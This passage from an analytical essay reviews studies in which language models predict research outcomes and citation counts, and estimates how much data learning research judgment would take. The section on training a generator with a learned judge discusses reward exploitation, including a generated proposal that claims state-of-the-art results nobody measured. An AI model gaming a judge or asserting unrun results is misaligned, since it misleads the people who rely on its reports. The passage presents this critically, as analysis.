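As few as 34 records made a visible difference. The gains tended to be larger where the model had more records, from 0.14 with 34 to about 0.33 with 457 or 536. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence of how accuracy depends on the number of outcomes. The comparison with ridge regression is stronger evidence about prior knowledge, because the language model predicted better in every row from the same outcomes.

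The records also helped with systems they didn't cover. With 244 records from four small language models, the average correlation on a fifth rose from 0.63 to 0.73. A learner that relies on similarity to old settings can still be wrong about new ones. Variants of a training method called Muon had mostly improved the other systems, so a method that looks up the most similar past experiments predicted that one variant would improve the fifth system by 0.018. That system already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. The language model with no records had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035.

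Wang and colleagues tested this transfer only among language models of the same general type, with 100 million to 190 million parameters, so their experiments can't show whether lessons from small models hold for models thousands of times larger. The outcomes were also expensive to produce. The full set of 2,653 records took 171,862 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, or about 65 hours per record. At $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $340,000.

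A model that predicts experimental results well could eventually serve as the simulator that research lacks. Wang and colleagues mention a system, WMRL, that trains a research agent by rewarding it according to the results a language model predicts, without running the experiments. Episodes then take less time and compute, but the agent picks up the predictor's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

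### Training on six thousand comparisons

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model on past results to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Each pair came from a comparison in a conference paper, such as one between two methods for getting round a chatbot's safety training, and the idea that won on more benchmarks counted as better. They used 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ends, so the model had to predict results published after that date.

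Before training, GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 52 per cent of the time, even with a search tool that found related papers. Training on the 6,000 pairs raised its score to 77 per cent. The same pairs raised GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, only from 45 to 54 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research. This is good evidence that the number of outcomes needed depends on the model as well as the task, since GPT-4.1 gained nearly three times as many percentage points from the same outcomes.

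The scoring exaggerates what the models learned about research. The team showed each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25 per cent, and one that always chose the first idea would score zero. Training can therefore raise the score just by teaching the model to ignore the order. That can't explain all of the rise to 77 per cent, though, because a model that ignored the order but otherwise guessed at random would score 50 per cent.

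A model might also learn shortcuts. Authors usually publish methods that beat older ones, so always choosing the newer idea could look like good judgment. Wen and colleagues found that the model was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea also made little difference to accuracy, but the model was slightly more likely to choose ideas with longer descriptions.

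The comparison with people is less convincing than the test on 1,585 pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9 per cent of the time, and the trained system was right 64.4 per cent of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the difference would be only 1.5 times its own standard error. The experts also spent about nine minutes on each pair, less than most people spend choosing a project.

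The team also tried the system on unpublished projects, which no model could have read about, and it was right 63.6 per cent of the time. The test had only 35 ideas, so the standard error is about eight points, assuming 35 independent comparisons. Accuracy on new ideas may well be lower than the 77 per cent.

### Training on citations

Citations provide far more outcomes to learn from, and Tong and colleagues used their pairs of papers to train several open models. A model reads the titles and abstracts of both papers and is rewarded for picking the one with more citations. As in Wen and colleagues' test, a pair counts as correct only if the model is right in both orders of presentation.

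Training on 720,341 verdicts raised the score of Qwen3-30B, the largest of their newer models, from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent on a test of 1,000 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which has more general ability, came within about a point of that, at 81.6 per cent, with no training on these pairs. It may have done well partly because its pretraining included discussions of the papers.

Tong and colleagues report that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Going from one pair to 720,341 takes about 19 doublings. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved by 19.2 points overall, so if the relation held throughout, it gained about one point per doubling. The last 360,000 pairs would then have added about one point, and a thousandth of the data would have been enough for about half of the improvement.

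They also trained versions of each model on the 75,530 computer-science pairs alone and tested them on the same 1,000 pairs from all fields. This makes it possible to see what the other nine-tenths of the data added:

| Model, with billions of adjustable numbers | Untrained | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 5.3% | 55.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 28.0% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
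| Qwen2.5, 7 | 50.2% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 | 58.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 | 63.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 | 58.1% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 | 69.7% | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The smallest model scored only 5.3 per cent before training because it was sensitive to the order, and most of its huge gain probably came from losing that sensitivity. Among the larger models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 did as well with a tenth of the data, all from one field, as with the whole set, but both versions of Qwen3 did clearly better with data from every field. A large model can therefore sometimes apply judgment learned in one field to others without new outcomes, but not reliably.

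Biology was harder for Qwen3-30B. After training on all the arXiv fields, its accuracy on 160 pairs from bioRxiv, an online repository for a field that the training data barely covered, rose from 65.0 to 70.6 per cent, a gain of nine pairs. The Qwen3 models did better on later papers than on biology. Qwen3-30B scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Tong and colleagues also tested 194 pairs published after the model's release, which it could not have read in pretraining, and training still improved accuracy by about 12 points. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 73.9 per cent on the 2025 papers, compared with 81.5 on the main test.

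The most obvious objection is that citations measure attention as well as quality, so a model could learn to recognise fashionable topics and famous groups. Tong and colleagues ran two more tests to address this, one with pairs of papers linked to the same university researcher and the other with pairs on closely matched topics. Training improved both Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 points on these tests, so fame and topic can't explain all of what the models learned. The researchers agree that some bias remains.

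Another of their results strengthens the objection. In 86.3 per cent of pairs, the citation-trained Qwen3-30B correctly predicted which paper received more attention in news and social media. If a model predicts publicity as well as it predicts research quality, it has probably learned something about both. In 88.5 per cent of pairs, Qwen3-30B also correctly predicted which paper reviewers scored higher, but those pairs matched some of the best-rated papers with some of the worst.

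Another problem is that an abstract usually describes finished work. It may say that the method beat all others or that the effect was large, which a researcher choosing a project can't know. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried to remove this information by using a language model to extract each paper's goal and proposed idea without the results. They also criticise Tong and colleagues for reducing citation counts to a winner and a loser, which discards information, and for comparing papers with different goals.

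Kale and colleagues trained a model on about 35,000 computer-science papers to place each paper in one of five levels by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. It chose the right level 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5 without this training and about 20 per cent for guessing. It was within one level of the right one for 90.6 per cent of papers. The training and test papers came from the same years, 2010 to 2024, so the training data already showed which topics became popular in each period, which someone judging a new idea doesn't yet know.

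Both projects show that a model can learn to predict citations from far fewer outcomes than the game programs needed, but not that it can choose good research.

### Using the learned judge to train a generator

A model that judges ideas could also provide the rewards for a second model that proposes them. Like self-play, this would supply as many graded episodes as anyone wanted, but the grades would be imperfect predictions. Whereas a Go program can raise its score only by winning, the second model could raise its score without improving its ideas, by finding wording that the judge overrates.

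Tong and colleagues trained two such generators and had three other language models compare their ideas with those of the untrained versions. The larger generator won 81.5 per cent of the comparisons. Much of this had little to do with citations, because a generator trained with an untrained judge won 73.0 per cent. The citation-trained judge made a larger difference on papers published after the training period, where the win rates were 83.0 and 70.5 per cent. The researchers defend using language models as evaluators by pointing out that the three together identified the more cited paper in 84.4 per cent of pairs of real papers. But the generator was rewarded in training for impressing a judge, and real papers aren't written to do that, so the models may be less reliable when they evaluate its ideas.

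Kale and colleagues trained the judge and the generator on separate sets of papers to make such exploitation less likely. The share of ideas rated as having high potential rose from 31 to 52 per cent, by majority vote of three evaluating models. But the individual ratings varied widely, with 82 per cent of the trained generator's ideas passing under GPT-4.1 and only 20 per cent under GPT-5.1.

One idea that Kale and colleagues present as a success shows how exploitation could happen. The research goal was to detect attempts to fool face-recognition systems. The trained generator's proposal included a claim that its method achieves state-of-the-art results on two standard datasets with much less data than usual, although nobody had run the method. The untrained model's proposal included no such claim. One example can't show that the judge rewarded the claim, but we would expect such a claim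 if some descriptions in the training data still contained results.

Neither team carried out the ideas, so the improvement is only in how other models rated them. A laboratory that used such a system would need to keep testing some of the proposals and retraining the judge model on the results. The model's grades would reduce the number of real experiments the laboratory needed, but only as long as they matched the results of those experiments.

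### How much information an outcome carries

Counting outcomes treats each one as an equal lesson, although some tell a learner much more than others. Information theory measures the difference in bits. If a program wins with probability *p*, the result of a game carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when wins and losses are equally likely and less otherwise. A program that wins 90 per cent of its games gets 0.47 bits from each result, and one that wins 99 per cent gets 0.08. This is one reason to train against equally strong opponents.

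A win or loss carries at most one bit, so the final results of Rerun's 87 million games contained at most 87 million bits, or about 11 megabytes. Its network has 158.5 million parameters, so the results supplied at most about half a bit per parameter. Rerun also learned from rewards during its games, and AlphaGo Zero learned from its search as well as from final results.

Each citation pair carries at most one bit, and less if its label may be wrong. With a one in nine chance of error, as in the earlier example of papers with 26 and 18 citations, the label carries 1 − H(1/9), or about half a bit. A label with five equally common levels carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so the 35,000 labels that Kale and colleagues used contain about 81,000 bits before allowing for noise.

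An experiment's measured score can carry more than a verdict of better or worse. If the true effects of different ideas have a standard deviation σ, repeated runs of the same idea vary by s, and both follow bell curves, a single measurement carries

½ log₂(1 + σ² ÷ s²)

bits. With effects that vary by three percentage points and runs that vary by one, this is 1.7 bits. Ten measurements of unrelated properties would carry ten times as much. A researcher's notes on why an experiment failed may be worth more again, because they can rule out a whole family of ideas at once.

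Richer feedback helps only if someone has checked it against what happened. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that led to correct answers. Its accuracy was 48 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when it was trained on the results alone. They think the reasoning was often unsound, because the untrained model was guessing and some bad arguments lead to the right answer by luck.

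A standard result in learning theory shows how information and prior knowledge fit together. Suppose a learner has K possible rules for telling good projects from bad ones, one of the rules is perfect, and the verdicts contain no errors. To be 1 − δ sure of finding a rule that is wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time, it is enough to have

(ln K + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

outcomes. With a million possible rules, an error rate of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, that is (13.8 + 3.0) ÷ 0.1 = 168. With 10¹⁰⁰ possible rules it is about 2,300.

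Prior knowledge reduces K, because a learner who knows the subject can rule out most candidate rules before seeing any outcomes. But the number of outcomes needed depends on the logarithm of K, so cutting it a thousandfold means reducing K from, for example, a number with a million digits to one with a thousand. Prior knowledge could achieve this in a model that had already learned nearly everything relevant and only needed to learn which of its habits to rely on. This would also explain how training on a single mathematics problem could help a model as much as training on 1,200.

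### How large a reduction would be enough

Nobody has measured how much prior knowledge reduces the number of outcomes needed to learn research judgment. The experiments in this section used between 34 and 720,341 outcomes. Rerun played 2.6 million times as many games as the smallest of these numbers and 120 times as many as the largest. These ratios don't measure the reduction, because none of the models learned to choose research as well as Rerun plays Dota 2.

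The table illustrates how large the reduction would have to be, assuming that learning research judgment from nothing would take as many outcomes as one of the games. Each game's number is divided by 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The last two columns show how long the hypothetical laboratory from the previous section would need to collect the number of outcomes based on Rerun.

| Assumed reduction | Outcomes needed, from AlphaGo Zero | From Rerun | From OpenAI Five | Time with short experiments | Time with month-long projects |
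|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 29,000 | 87,000 | 530,000 | 7 years | 1,600 years |
| 10⁴ | 2,900 | 8,700 | 53,000 | 8 months | 160 years |
| 10⁵ | 290 | 870 | 5,300 | 24 days | 16 years |

With a 10,000-fold reduction, one researcher's 16,000 outcomes would be enough by the Rerun figure, and so would a year of the laboratory's short experiments. Even with a 100,000-fold reduction, one career would contain too few large projects. It contains 210, so five researchers would have to pool their complete career records to reach the 870 needed. If the verdicts were as noisy as conference decisions, every number of outcomes in the table would be about four times as large, and the laboratory's month-long projects would take 64 years to supply enough.
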